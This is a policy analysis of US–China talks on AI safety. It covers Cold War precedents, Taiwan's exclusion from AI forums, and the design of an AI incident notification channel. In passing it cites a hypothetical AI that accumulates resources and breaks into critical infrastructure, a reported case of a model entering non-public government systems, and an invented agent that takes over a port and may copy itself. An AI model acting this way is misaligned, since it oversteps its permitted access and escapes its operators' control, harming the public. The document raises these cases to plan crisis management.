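### Vietnam, Berlin and Taiwan

Most of these crises took place in countries that neither superpower claimed. By going ahead with the 1972 summit after Nixon mined Haiphong, Brezhnev risked looking like a poor defender of an ally. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so a Chinese leader would find it much harder to justify overlooking an American provocation there to a domestic audience. But mining a harbour used by Soviet ships was also far more violent than selling weapons to Taiwan or sending a politician there. The 1972 summit therefore shows that a government can tolerate a great deal for a meeting it wants, but it is weak evidence of what Beijing would tolerate over Taiwan.

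Berlin is a closer parallel. West Berlin was a Western-backed enclave inside East Germany, and both superpowers had tied their prestige to its future. The Soviets blockaded it in 1948, and East Germany walled it off in 1961. Washington and Moscow still signed an agreement to set up a hotline for emergencies less than two years after the wall went up, while the city's status remained in dispute.

SALT I came after both sides had made progress on Berlin. In January 1971 Kissinger proposed tying talks on Western access to the city to progress on SALT, and tying SALT to a Soviet freeze on new offensive missiles. He moved the Berlin talks into his private channel with Dobrynin, as the State Department's *A Key Point in Our Relationship* describes. Dobrynin in turn tried to make a summit depend on Berlin. That September the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France reached an agreement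 that protected access and left their legal disagreements about the city unresolved. Washington and Beijing similarly left their disagreements over Taiwan unresolved in the 1972 communiqué. SALT I followed eight months after the Berlin agreement.

Linkage seems to have helped over West Berlin because each side had something to offer on both the city and arms control. Washington and Beijing would find it harder to repeat over Taiwan. The Western powers had troops in West Berlin and occupation rights dating from 1945, while Washington has no defence treaty with Taiwan. Beijing also claims Taiwan as Chinese territory, whereas Moscow did not claim West Berlin as Soviet territory. West Germany negotiated its own treaties with Moscow, but Taipei would be excluded from the talks if Washington and Beijing made a similar bargain.

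If the Berlin case applies to Taiwan, the United States and China could set up a channel for discussing AI incidents while the Taiwan dispute remains unresolved, but ambitious limits on AI may have to wait until tensions in the strait ease. This inference rests on one case, and China's opening to Washington probably contributed as much to SALT I as the Berlin agreement did.

Kissinger's 1969 objection applies here too. If an incident channel makes military drills around Taiwan less likely to end in accidental war, Beijing might feel freer to hold them. The naval agreement offers some reassurance, since the US and Soviet fleets had fewer dangerous encounters after their governments signed it. But it did not stop the Soviet Union from intervening in Africa or invading Afghanistan.

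### Whether AI has an equivalent of nuclear parity

By the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and neither could expect to escape that threat by building more missiles. Soviet leaders also valued arms control as recognition that their country was America's equal. The AI rivalry between the US and China is less settled, and leaders in either country might still hope to win. That gives them less reason to accept limits, although it does not reduce the danger from accidents or terrorists.

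The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT agreements despite suspicions much like those that now surround US–China talks on AI. In early 1972 Dobrynin asked Kissinger whether a freeze on missile submarines was meant to halt the Soviet programme while the United States prepared a better submarine. When Kissinger then offered to let Moscow have more submarines than Washington, Dobrynin was still suspicious. "There must be some angle. What is it?" he asked. Many Chinese experts now wonder the same about American safety proposals. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, worries that Beijing wants talks in order to catch up. Shevchenko wrote that Moscow had hoped SALT would give it time to narrow the technological gap.

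They could do so partly because each side could check the other's compliance. SALT II would have limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, and later to 2,250. Satellites could photograph many of these, and both sides promised not to interfere with the satellites. AI has no unit that can be counted as clearly as launchers and bombers.

Specialists disagree about how useful the nuclear precedent is. Sebastian Mallaby cites it in favour of an AI safety agreement, while McGuire points out that China never had a fright like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

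The hotline is a stronger precedent than SALT. A hotline doesn't require the two sides to count anything, and the weaker side gives up nothing by answering it. McGuire has a point about fear, since the hotline remained only an idea for eight years before the Cuban missile crisis. But Beijing agreed to an AI incident channel in September 2026 without a comparable crisis, five months after the Mythos announcement had alarmed officials in both capitals.

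## Taiwan's absence from AI summits and UN bodies

Taiwan takes no part in the US–China talks on AI, and its government has no seat at most of the larger international meetings on the subject. China attends many of those meetings and objects when a host treats Taiwan as a government. So far the meetings have mostly produced general statements, which Taiwan can follow without signing. Rules on advanced chips would be harder to manage without Taiwan, because its factories make most of those chips.

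### What Resolution 2758 settled

The ROC was a founding member of the United Nations and held China's seat until 1971, although after 1949 it governed little more than Taiwan. On 25 October 1971 the General Assembly gave the seat to the PRC by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions. *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758 (XXVI)* (reproduced by the Chinese Consulate General in Ho Chi Minh City, 2025) recognises the PRC's representatives as China's only lawful representatives at the UN and decides "to expel forthwith the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", then the ROC's president. ISDP (2025), a Swedish think tank, notes that the resolution does not clearly mention Taiwan or its status.

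Beijing reads Resolution 2758 as covering Taiwan. *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025), from the Chinese Consulate General in Medan, says the resolution settled the representation of the whole of China, "including Taiwan". Beijing added those two words, and they follow from the resolution only if Taiwan is already part of the PRC's China, which is the point in dispute.

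The United States holds that UN General Assembly Resolution 2758 decided only who represents China at the UN. It supports Taiwan's membership of organisations that do not require statehood, and its "meaningful participation" in the rest. Britain takes the same position. Baroness Chapman, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament in December 2024 that the resolution "did not make a determination over the status of Taiwan". Taiwan's government goes further, saying that Beijing has no right to speak for Taiwan's people at the UN because only the government they elect can do so.

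UN officials have often sided with Beijing. The Global Taiwan Institute (2021) quotes the UN as saying that it considered Taiwan "for all purposes" part of the PRC, and objects that the PRC has never governed the island. In *The Distortion of UN Resolution 2758 to Limit Taiwan's Access*, Drun and Glaser (2022) accuse Beijing of claiming that the resolution covers more than it does. Taiwan's foreign ministry helped pay for their report, but anyone can check the short resolution's wording.

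According to the German Marshall Fund's *Exposing the PRC's Distortion of UN General Assembly Resolution 2758*, Beijing could more credibly claim that using force against Taiwan would be lawful if other governments accepted its reading of the resolution. Both capitals therefore have a reason to fight over a nameplate for Taiwan at an AI meeting, even if the meeting achieves little.

### Who attended the AI forums

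The resolution applies to the UN and its related organisations. The AI summits held since 2023 were not UN events, so their hosts could legally have invited Taiwan. Chapman was asked whether Britain would support Taiwan's participation in future summits, and replied that each host decides who attends.

| Forum | China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Attended | Not on the official list |
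| Seoul summit, May 2024 | Joined the talks but did not sign the ministers' statement | Not among the signatories |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Attended | Officials on the programme of a side event |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Endorsed the declaration | Four experts attended; not among the endorsers |
| International network of AI safety institutes | Not a member | Not a member |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Has experts on it | No known member |
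| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Entitled to attend as a UN member | No government seat |

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the Chinese government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent among the guests at the Bletchley Park summit in England. It also lists Nvidia, Arm and Samsung, but not Taiwan's government or TSMC. Inviting a private company would have raised fewer questions of sovereignty than inviting a minister, so TSMC's absence may simply mean that the organisers were thinking about people who build AI models rather than people who make chips.

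Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China took part in the talks but did not sign, according to The Independent, so leaving Taiwan out did not secure China's signature.

Taiwanese officials came closer to taking part in the Paris summit. On 11 February 2025, a university event linked to the summit listed a deputy digital minister among its speakers (ENS-PSL, *Yi-Jing Lin*). The programme also listed Audrey Tang, a former digital minister, as "Taiwan Cyber Ambassador" (ENS-PSL, *Audrey Tang*). Tang later described going to the summit at the request of Taiwan's missions abroad to share the island's experience.

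A year later, Taiwan's representative in India told the Indian news agency ANI that four Taiwanese experts had come to the New Delhi summit as a delegation and would also serve as panellists (republished in Asianet Newsable, 2026). One of them, the law professor Liu Ching-yi, said Taiwan should use its advantage in chips "to gain more of a say" in international AI cooperation (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwanese experts see model for 'sovereign AI' development in India*, 2026). But governments made the decisions at the summit, and Taiwan is not on the list of endorsers that India's Ministry of External Affairs published for the summit's non-binding declaration. Washington and Beijing both endorsed it (Fortune, 2026).

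The network of safety institutes, where government testers compare methods for evaluating models, is a different case because China is not a member either. The AI Security Institute (2026), the British member, lists institutes in Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. These members are not leaving out Taiwan to keep a place for China. They may want to avoid a protest from Beijing, or Taiwan may never have asked to join.

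The UN bodies are the hardest for Taiwan to enter. The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, so a Taiwanese scientist could in principle be one of them, but the UN would probably list that person as Chinese. The Dialogue is a meeting of governments and other interested groups, and its first session is planned for Geneva in July 2026. A Taiwanese company or charity might be able to take part, though the UN has turned away visitors who showed Taiwanese passports at its buildings. The United States, Taiwan's most powerful supporter, is in a weak position to help because it opposed the panel and Donald Trump has rejected any global mechanism to control AI.

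### Whether a forum has had to choose

No AI summit host is known to have invited Taiwan's government and then withdrawn the invitation, or to have been told that China would stay away if Taiwan attended. Hosts may have settled the question of Taiwan's attendance privately, or assumed China would object and never raised it.

The public argument before Bletchley was about China, which some people wanted Britain to exclude. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, answered that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers (*UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*). India also invited China to its summit, while the two countries were cautiously mending relations (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit*).

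The closest test came in March 2024 at a US-backed democracy summit in Seoul, which was not mainly about AI. Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, appeared in a video that the organisers had not announced and said Taiwan was willing to help make AI develop safely. China publicly criticised South Korea over Taiwan's involvement, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Two days later Tang told reporters that the speech was made in a private capacity, Taiwan News reported. South Korea was careful even though China was not a guest at the summit, so it did not risk a Chinese withdrawal.

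### APEC and the World Trade Organization

China and Taiwan both belong to two important international bodies. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) is made up of "economies", and Taiwan joined it in 1991, with China and Hong Kong, as "Chinese Taipei". The World Trade Organization (WTO) admits customs territories as well as states. Taiwan joined in January 2002, three weeks after China, as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". Beijing has already raised chips at the WTO, where Taiwan is a full member, by bringing a complaint about American chip controls in December 2022.

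In August 2025, Taiwan's digital minister attended APEC's meeting of digital and AI ministers in South Korea and spoke about transparency in AI governance, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. A Taiwanese minister can therefore take part in official AI talks with a Chinese delegation, provided Taiwan participates under an acceptable name and in an acceptable setting.

The APEC meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026 showed how much negotiation Taiwan's participation takes when China is the host. SETN's *新聞幕後／爭平等尊嚴參與！兩岸為APEC磋商17次 認邀請函爭議屬特例* (2026) reports a Taiwanese delegate as saying that the two sides had consulted 17 times, mainly about equal treatment and the delegates' safety, and that China had blocked a Taiwanese minister from attending. AsiaOne's *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an 'equal basis'* (2026) reports that Taipei had demanded a written guarantee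 of equal treatment. Taipei also complained that its invitation came by email when it expected a letter. It called all this a special case that set no precedent.

Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office described the same arrangement differently, naming its one-China principle as a condition of attendance, along with APEC's memorandum and past practice (Global Times' *Taiwan region can attend APEC meeting by following one-China principle* (2026)). Taipei does not accept that principle but still attended, and its envoy, Stan Shih, sat in a leaders' meeting that covered AI and digital trade, among other subjects (EconoTimes' *Taiwan Keeps APEC Seat as Scholars Warn of Great-Power Exclusion* (2026)). The ambiguous name let both governments attend while disagreeing about what it meant, much as the 1972 communiqué did for Washington and Beijing.

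Taiwan's entry into APEC and the WTO would be difficult to repeat in a new body. China and Taiwan joined APEC together and the WTO within weeks of each other, when Beijing also wanted to join. Beijing has no such reason to accept Taiwan in an AI body it has already joined.

### Taiwan's own AI rules and contacts

Taiwan has meanwhile been writing rules much like those of its partners. Its cabinet approved a draft AI Basic Act in August 2025, based on principles that include human autonomy, privacy and safety, according to *荷蘭 World Summit AI論壇參訪行程* (王, 2025). A science official wrote that report after going to a commercial AI conference in Amsterdam to study other countries' rules. The legislature passed the act in December 2025. The act sets principles and gives ministries tasks, such as classifying AI systems by risk, but leaves most binding rules for later.

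The digital ministry also opened an AI evaluation centre in December 2023. It tests products, beginning with language models, for accuracy, safety, privacy and other qualities. Its work is closer to product certification than to the research on extreme dangers that some foreign safety institutes do. Still, the centre could compare testing methods with those institutes without any government having to recognise Taiwan.

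Taiwan has been more able to take part in groups of democracies. In 2021 Tang and Taiwan's representative in Washington took part in a technology summit held by a US government commission on AI, where the US secretaries of state and defence spoke (Taipei Times, 2021). Taiwan has been an observer in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments concerned with rights on the internet, since 2023, and it co-signed the group's statement on AI and human rights in 2025 (Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, *International AI Initiatives*). Its officials also speak at conferences, and in December 2024 a deputy minister shared a panel in Brussels with a senior European Commission official (Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, *Deputy Minister Yi-Jing Lin Attend the International Artificial Intelligence Summit*, 2024).

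These contacts keep Taiwan informed about what its partners are doing, but they give it no way to warn Chinese officials about an AI accident or to hear from them about one.

### The World Health Assembly

Public health is the best guide to how exclusion affects technical cooperation, because viruses, like software, cross the strait regardless of the dispute over Taiwan's status. The ROC lost its place in the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1972. When SARS reached Taiwan in March 2003, American experts arrived within days, but the WHO did not send its own until early May.

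From 2009 to 2016, Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly, the WHO's yearly meeting, as an observer called "Chinese Taipei". Beijing agreed to this while Taiwan's president was Ma Ying-jeou, who accepted a version of "one China". Beijing withdrew its agreement after voters elected Tsai Ing-wen, who did not accept one.

Observer status also gave Taiwan less access than it appeared to. By Taipei's count, the WHO admitted Taiwan to only 57 of the 187 technical meetings it applied to join between 2009 and 2019, a period that includes all its years as an observer. Specialists exchange most of their useful information at such meetings.

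On 31 December 2019, Taiwan's disease control agency emailed the WHO to ask about unusual pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, and mentioned that doctors had isolated the patients. Taipei later said that any expert would have taken this as a hint that the disease spread between people. The WHO replied that the email contained no such warning. Taiwan could write to the WHO but had no regular place in the discussions where officials might have asked what the email meant. Taiwan still controlled the virus better than most countries in 2020, so its exclusion may have harmed governments that could have learned from it sooner more than it harmed Taiwan.

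The same could happen with AI. Taiwan suffers many cyberattacks, and its engineers might be among the first to notice criminals using a new AI tool. They would probably tell Washington, which could tell Beijing, but a relayed warning would arrive later and Chinese officials might trust it less.

### Whether keeping China at the table is worth it

The case for leaving Taiwan out rests on how few international discussions of AI include China. Experts at a workshop before the Bletchley summit warned that China was likely to be shut out of discussions at the OECD and the G7, both groups of mostly rich democracies, and would resist rules that Western states had begun writing without it. According to GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, one participant disagreed and did not want China invited. China, unlike Taiwan, builds some of the world's most capable models,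 so a host who could invite only one of them should choose China for a discussion of how such models fail or how terrorists might misuse them.

That argument does not apply to the network of AI safety institutes, which China does not belong to. China might protest if the network invited Taiwan, but it has no cooperation within the group to withdraw.

It is also weaker for rules on computing power. If governments agreed to limit the largest training runs, inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips exist and who owns them, and the easiest place to count chips is the factory. Taiwan's government has legal authority over the factories, so it would have to let inspectors in or collect the figures itself. Washington could get much of this information through its export rules and its 2026 trade agreement with Taipei, but Beijing would have little reason to trust numbers that came only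 from the Americans.

Taiwan's absence from AI summits and UN bodies has so far harmed its own standing more than AI safety, because Washington has kept chip controls out of its AI talks with Beijing and no summit has adopted binding limits on computing power. The absence would matter more for safety if either of these changed.

### Participation without membership

Several arrangements would give Taiwan a role without settling its status. The Strategist's *UN Resolution 2758 was never about Taiwan. Beijing just pretends it was* points out that the Holy See and Palestine are UN observers, and that the Red Cross and the EU are deeply involved in the UN's work. Britain supports observer or guest status for Taiwan where membership requires statehood, and seeks to meet Taiwanese representatives on the sidelines of international events.

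| Arrangement | Precedent | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Member under another name | APEC and the WTO | Beijing would have to agree, or join at the same time |
| Observer | World Health Assembly, 2009–2016 | Beijing can withdraw its consent |
| Individual experts | New Delhi summit | They cannot commit the government |
| Side meetings | Paris summit | Chinese officials are unlikely to come |
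| Inspections without a seat | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Taiwan takes on duties without a vote |

The easiest ways for Taiwan to take part are to send experts to panels and guests to side meetings. It already does both, but access depends on the type of forum. In the Brookings conversation from Geneva, R. David Edelman said that when UN diplomats call a process "intergovernmental", they generally mean that companies and civil society are not invited. Such a process would exclude TSMC as well as Taiwan's ministers. Taiwan has more to gain from forums that include companies and scholars alongside officials, as the AI summits have done.

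Edelman also heard people in Geneva call for an AI version of the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites. The IAEA's work in Taiwan is the most useful precedent for chips. Taiwan lost its membership after Resolution 2758, but the agency still inspects the island's nuclear facilities under an agreement that includes the United States. China has tolerated these inspections for half a century, partly because it does not want Taiwan to have nuclear weapons. It might accept inspectors in Taiwanese chip plants if they also gave Beijing reliable figures on American computing power.

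## How a channel could survive a Taiwan Strait crisis

The AI incident channel agreed in September 2026 would matter most when Beijing had good reason to ignore it. Washington and Beijing have had crisis lines since 1998, but Chinese officials did not take American calls in two well-known emergencies.

### How the existing lines performed

On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea, killing the Chinese pilot. The damaged American plane landed on the island of Hainan, where China held its crew of 24 for 11 days. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, but for hours no one in authority returned his calls. A common explanation is that nobody in Beijing wanted to speak before the leadership had settled its position.

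The two governments had set up a leaders' hotline and begun maritime safety talks in 1998. The scheduled meetings did not help on the day of the collision, though officers held a special session that September to review it.

In 2008 the two defence ministries added a telephone link, on which one side has to request a call and the other has to accept it. During the balloon affair of 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart on it, but the Chinese military did not connect the call, according to Kimmel, in *how trump and xi can do ai safety*. China's defence ministry said that by shooting the balloon down Washington had failed to create a proper atmosphere for talking. The diplomats Wang Yi and Secretary of State Antony Blinken did meet, in Munich two weeks later.

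The defence link has worked at least once. In autumn 2020, American officials learned that Chinese commanders feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, reportedly used the link to promise his Chinese counterpart that he would call before any attack (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). Ruhl points out that most such calls are secret, so the known cases may make these lines look worse than they are.

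Milley was offering reassurance about something Beijing feared. In 2001 Washington wanted its crew back, and in 2023 it called just after shooting down a Chinese balloon. Three cases are weak evidence, but they suggest a warning will get through more easily than a demand.

### Seat belts and speeding

Chinese officials have long compared crisis lines to seat belts, which make a reckless driver feel safe enough to speed. In their view, American commanders may run patrols and surveillance flights closer to China if they know a telephone call can keep a collision from escalating. In Singapore in June 2023, China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, said the best way to prevent accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away.

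Austin told the same conference that dialogue was a necessity and not a reward. In Washington's view, American forces will keep operating wherever international law allows, so suspending talks does not reduce their operations. The record supports this view, since American ships and aircraft kept operating near China during the 15 months in 2022 and 2023 when Beijing refused the maritime talks. Beijing can answer that the United States would have gone further if the talks had continued, but nobody can test that claim.

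The objection applies to some AI incidents better than others. Ruhl imagines an American drone losing contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington calling to say that whatever the drone does next is unintended. A Chinese officer could reasonably complain that the call makes it easier to send half-tested drones there. In Ruhl's other example, an AI system from a third country starts accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. In that case neither power is behaving recklessly, and both would want the call.

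### What is public about the AI incident channel

Just after meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American proposal as a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Bessent said in November that the wider AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported.

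Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese list of the September summit's results, covers the channel in one sentence. In a separate paragraph, it reports that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The governments have not explained how the channel and the memorandum would connect, which could matter a great deal if nobody knows at first whether an incident is military.

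| Question | Public by mid-November 2026 | Undecided or undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prompt warning of serious AI incidents | Whether it covers military systems |
| Staff | Nothing; Bessent's and He's teams discussed the idea | Which agencies, and whether someone is on duty at night |
| Trigger | A serious incident involving the sender's own models | What counts as serious; what to do if the origin is unknown |
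| Response | Nothing | Whether the other side must reply, and how fast |

The trigger is probably the hardest of these to settle. EconoTimes mentions a June 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The service was Australian and the harm seems to have been small, but a Chinese official might still want to know that an American model had entered a government system. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for such decisions, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

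Differing terminology could also keep officials from using the channel. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the presidents agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI". An American official who took "super intelligence" literally might decide that an accident with an ordinary model did not qualify for the channel.

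Neither Bessent's department nor He's trade negotiators investigate failures in AI systems. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren offer the most detailed public design for a channel. They propose a coordinating group led by appointed representatives, with subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity staff and companies. The group would define incidents, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review each incident afterwards.

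### Where to put the channel and when to meet

One option is to leave the channel with the economic ministries. Beijing has usually spared trade talks when it protests over Taiwan. Ng reports that the new Board of Trade, set up for those talks, held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that a working group on agriculture is due to follow. Beijing would find it awkward to publicly cancel AI talks while its officials were discussing agricultural trade with the same American team.

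The US Treasury does not know what American warships and cyber units are doing. In a Taiwan crisis it would also be drawing up sanctions on Chinese banks, and that alone might lead Beijing to stop taking its calls.

Godek and Elmgren propose adapting existing defence channels to handle military AI incidents in the physical world, such as a stray drone. The officers on those lines would have better information. But in 2022 Beijing cancelled two of the three channels they name, and the third is the telephone link that the Chinese military would not connect in 2023.

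They also argue that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if the meetings are regular, narrow in subject and useful to both. They use the maritime talks as their model, despite the break in 2022–2023.

With fixed dates, the AI talks would not depend on the timing of summits. This would reduce the chance of another long gap like the one after Geneva, which Tsinghua CISS calls "remarkable". Neither side would have to ask for a meeting, which can look like weakness. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for "a habit of talking".

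A regular schedule also allows for meetings that seem unproductive. In the Brookings conversation from Geneva, Ryan Hass says the unofficial dialogue he knows best has often seemed to achieve nothing for several meetings and then moved forward suddenly. Presidents who want an announcement have less patience for such slow periods. Officials would also have to agree on each agenda beforehand, which they had not done for the 2024 Geneva meeting that Hass calls "shambolic".

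The drawback is that a fixed date gives Beijing something to cancel, and everyone notices an empty chair on a known day.

### Who may send a notice

If officials were waiting for instructions in 2001, a similar wait could be much more dangerous in a crisis involving AI. Ruhl thinks the two governments might have only minutes to act together in his second example. Duty staff would therefore need authority to send a first notice without asking a minister.

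A short standard form for incident notices would help. It could give the time of the incident, the systems affected, the model involved if known, and the sender's response so far, and leave the cause for later. Singer would keep methods for extracting sensitive data from models out of official talks, and a notice should likewise omit anything that would help someone repeat the attack.

The two sides would also need a threshold for using the channel. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends a way to define urgent safety concerns. Experts quoted in Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) see some promise in designated communication protocols. A workable rule might cover any AI system that interrupts power, ports, hospitals or payments in the other country, or that its operator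 has failed to stop within an hour.

Giving junior people this authority would be harder in practice. Chinese duty officers who report a Chinese company's failure could ruin their careers, and an American who sends a mistaken notice during a crisis might have to explain it to Congress. Companies will also often learn of a failure before governments do. ABC News reported that OpenAI called in September for secure channels between governments and the operators of critical infrastructure, but a company that has just lost control of a model may want to talk to its lawyers before anyone else.

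### Arrangements that need no bilateral meeting

Each government could instead announce rules for itself and invite the other to match them. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons this way, without a treaty. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has recommended "AI safety in parallel". Washington could declare, for example, that it will not use AI agents against civilian power grids, and Beijing could say the same a week later. This approach requires no meetings, so Beijing would have none to suspend. But declarations alone would give a government whose grid had just failed no way to ask whether the other had broken its word.

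A multilateral setting gives officials an excuse to talk, as the climate envoys found in Egypt in 2022. Since 2024, the United Nations has kept a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents, and governments can use it without a bilateral agreement. The Institute for Security and Technology, which published the article by Kelly and colleagues, is working on CATALINK, a global communications system meant to prevent or contain conflicts.

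R. David Edelman, who served on a UN group of government experts on cybersecurity, says that governments could adopt or reject such a group's ideas. He expects international organisations to have even more trouble keeping up with AI than national governments do. A UN setting would also leave out Taiwan, which would suffer most from a mistake in the strait.

Unofficial dialogues between experts could serve as a backup. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, cites a count of 12 such dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. Governments can deny any connection with what participants say, which is useful when officials are forbidden to meet. Kelly and Beall's *Ahead of Beijing* describes testing frameworks and building relationships in Shanghai and Beijing as preparation for serious talks. Contacts like these might survive a suspension and help officials restart afterwards, but they would be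 of little use during an incident. Sullivan says there is "no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement".

The experts may also be too hopeful about what governments will accept. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six people from unofficial dialogues or AI safety work, to rate 12 possible topics. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive official dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about almost every topic. The sample was small and came mostly from one diplomat's contacts, but the difference is what one would expect between people who have negotiated with Beijing and people who have not.

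### A promise to keep the line open

The two governments could also promise in writing not to suspend the incident channel because of another dispute. Officials in Beijing who wanted to answer a call could then cite that promise. Beijing would probably refuse a promise worded this plainly, since it would be admitting that the channel should stay open whatever Washington did about Taiwan.

Beijing might accept a limited promise that a duty officer will acknowledge every notice within 30 minutes. The officer would not have to meet anyone or believe the notice. The promise would also be easy to check, because the sender would know whether an acknowledgement had arrived in time. By contrast, Kimmel describes the 2015 US–Chinese pledge not to steal trade secrets through hacking for commercial gain as short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

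Operators of the US–Soviet hotline sent each other test messages every hour. Daily tests on the AI line would show that the equipment worked and that someone was there to answer. After a few hundred tests, replying during a crisis would seem less like a political decision.

The promise would also bind Washington, which called off Blinken's trip in 2023. It should be fairly easy to defend in Congress because it would not limit American companies. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* opposes enforceable limits on AI but treats crisis management channels as harmless to American development.

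### An invented example: the port of Xiamen

This example is invented. China has been blockading Taiwan for five days. American warships are nearby, but nobody has fired on them.

1. At 03:00 Beijing time an AI agent gets into the control systems of the port of Xiamen, on the Chinese side of the strait. The cranes stop and part of the city loses power. The port has been supplying the blockade.
2. By 03:40 Chinese engineers have traced some of the agent's traffic to rented servers in Oregon. The agent runs on a Chinese model that anyone can download.
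3. At 04:00 the American company that owns the servers spots the same accounts and tells the US government.
4. At 04:30 Chinese commanders ask permission to knock out Taiwan's power grid in reply.

The American duty officer has half an hour between the company's call and the commanders' request. In the channel Bessent describes, each government warns the other about incidents involving its own models. Here the model is Chinese, the servers are American and the operator is unknown, so each side could decide that the other should give notice first. A better rule would require any government to notify the other if it finds that the model, the servers or the suspected operator is under its jurisdiction.

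Suppose the American officer sends the short form at 04:15. The Chinese duty officer then has 15 minutes to get it to the commanders' advisers. If the Chinese officer works for a trade or internet agency with no direct line to the armed forces, the warning may arrive too late. The American officer must also tell the White House and the US Pacific command, whose crews could otherwise misread a sudden Chinese alert.

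Beijing would doubt nearly everything in the notice, because the port was helping the blockade, the traffic came from America, and a guilty government might also send a warning. Denying American responsibility would not help much. A duty officer would probably not know about a secret American operation, and one false denial could end the channel. The notice should therefore contain only what the officer can vouch for.

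Washington would be suspicious too. It would suspect that Beijing had staged the failure as an excuse to widen the war, or that any Chinese request for the server logs was an attempt to learn how the Americans trace intruders. Taiwanese hackers could also be responsible, with or without their government's knowledge. Washington would have to ask Taipei and pass the answer on to Beijing, which would assume that the two governments had agreed on a story.

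Washington could announce that the company will cut off the accounts at 05:00, and Beijing could check this for itself by having Chinese engineers watch the traffic stop. The cutoff might limit the damage and give Chinese leaders a reason to wait, but it would not prove American innocence, since a government can call off its own attack on schedule. If the agent had copied itself elsewhere, the cranes would stay idle and the announcement would look like a trick, so it should warn that copies may exist.

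| Design | What it would do in Xiamen | Where it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Economic ministries | Beijing may have left this line open | The Treasury is preparing sanctions, and the Chinese desk may not reach the commanders |
| Fixed dates | The duty officers already know each other and the form | The next meeting may be weeks away, if Beijing has not cancelled it |
| Technical staff with authority | The notice goes out in 15 minutes | They cannot speak for secret operations |
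| Parallel declarations | An American pledge to spare civilian grids makes an accident slightly more believable | The port supplies a blockade, so Beijing may think Washington regards it as a military target |
| Multilateral cover | Another government could relay the warning if the direct line were dead | Probably too slow, and Taipei is absent |
| Unofficial experts | They could help explain the agent's behaviour in the following days | They cannot confirm anything at 04:15, and Beijing may forbid its experts to reply |
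| Promise to acknowledge | Washington learns that the notice arrived | Beijing need not believe it or act on it |

In the first hour of a crisis, the notice and the acknowledgement matter most. The other arrangements mainly affect whether the line is still open on the fifth day of a blockade and whether the two duty officers know how to use it.

### The price of staying and the reward for leaving

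For Beijing, the main drawback of keeping a channel open during a crisis is that China appears to be doing business as usual with a government that helps Taiwan. Sending junior technical staff weakens that impression, because no minister is photographed at the meeting. Meeting in an economic or UN setting also helps, since Chinese officials can say they are there for something else. Acknowledging a message gives even less of that impression.

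Beijing gains more from cutting a channel when more people notice and when Washington misses it more. Presidential announcements increase both the publicity and the loss to Washington, as does relying on a single channel. Backup routes through the defence link, the UN directory and private experts would leave Washington less exposed. Parallel declarations involve no meeting that Beijing could cancel.

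Fixed dates and an advance promise make it easier for Chinese officials to turn up or answer, because they are only following the calendar or keeping China's word. But if the dates and the promise are public, breaking them is a stronger protest, which could give China a reason to do so. The governments could publish the general commitment and keep the timetable and the names of the duty staff private, although members of Congress who distrust the talks would want to see both.

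Xiamen is also a fairly easy case, because China is the victim and has good reason to read the notice. If the same agent had stopped the cranes in Los Angeles, Washington would need an explanation from Beijing, which might prefer not to give one during a blockade.
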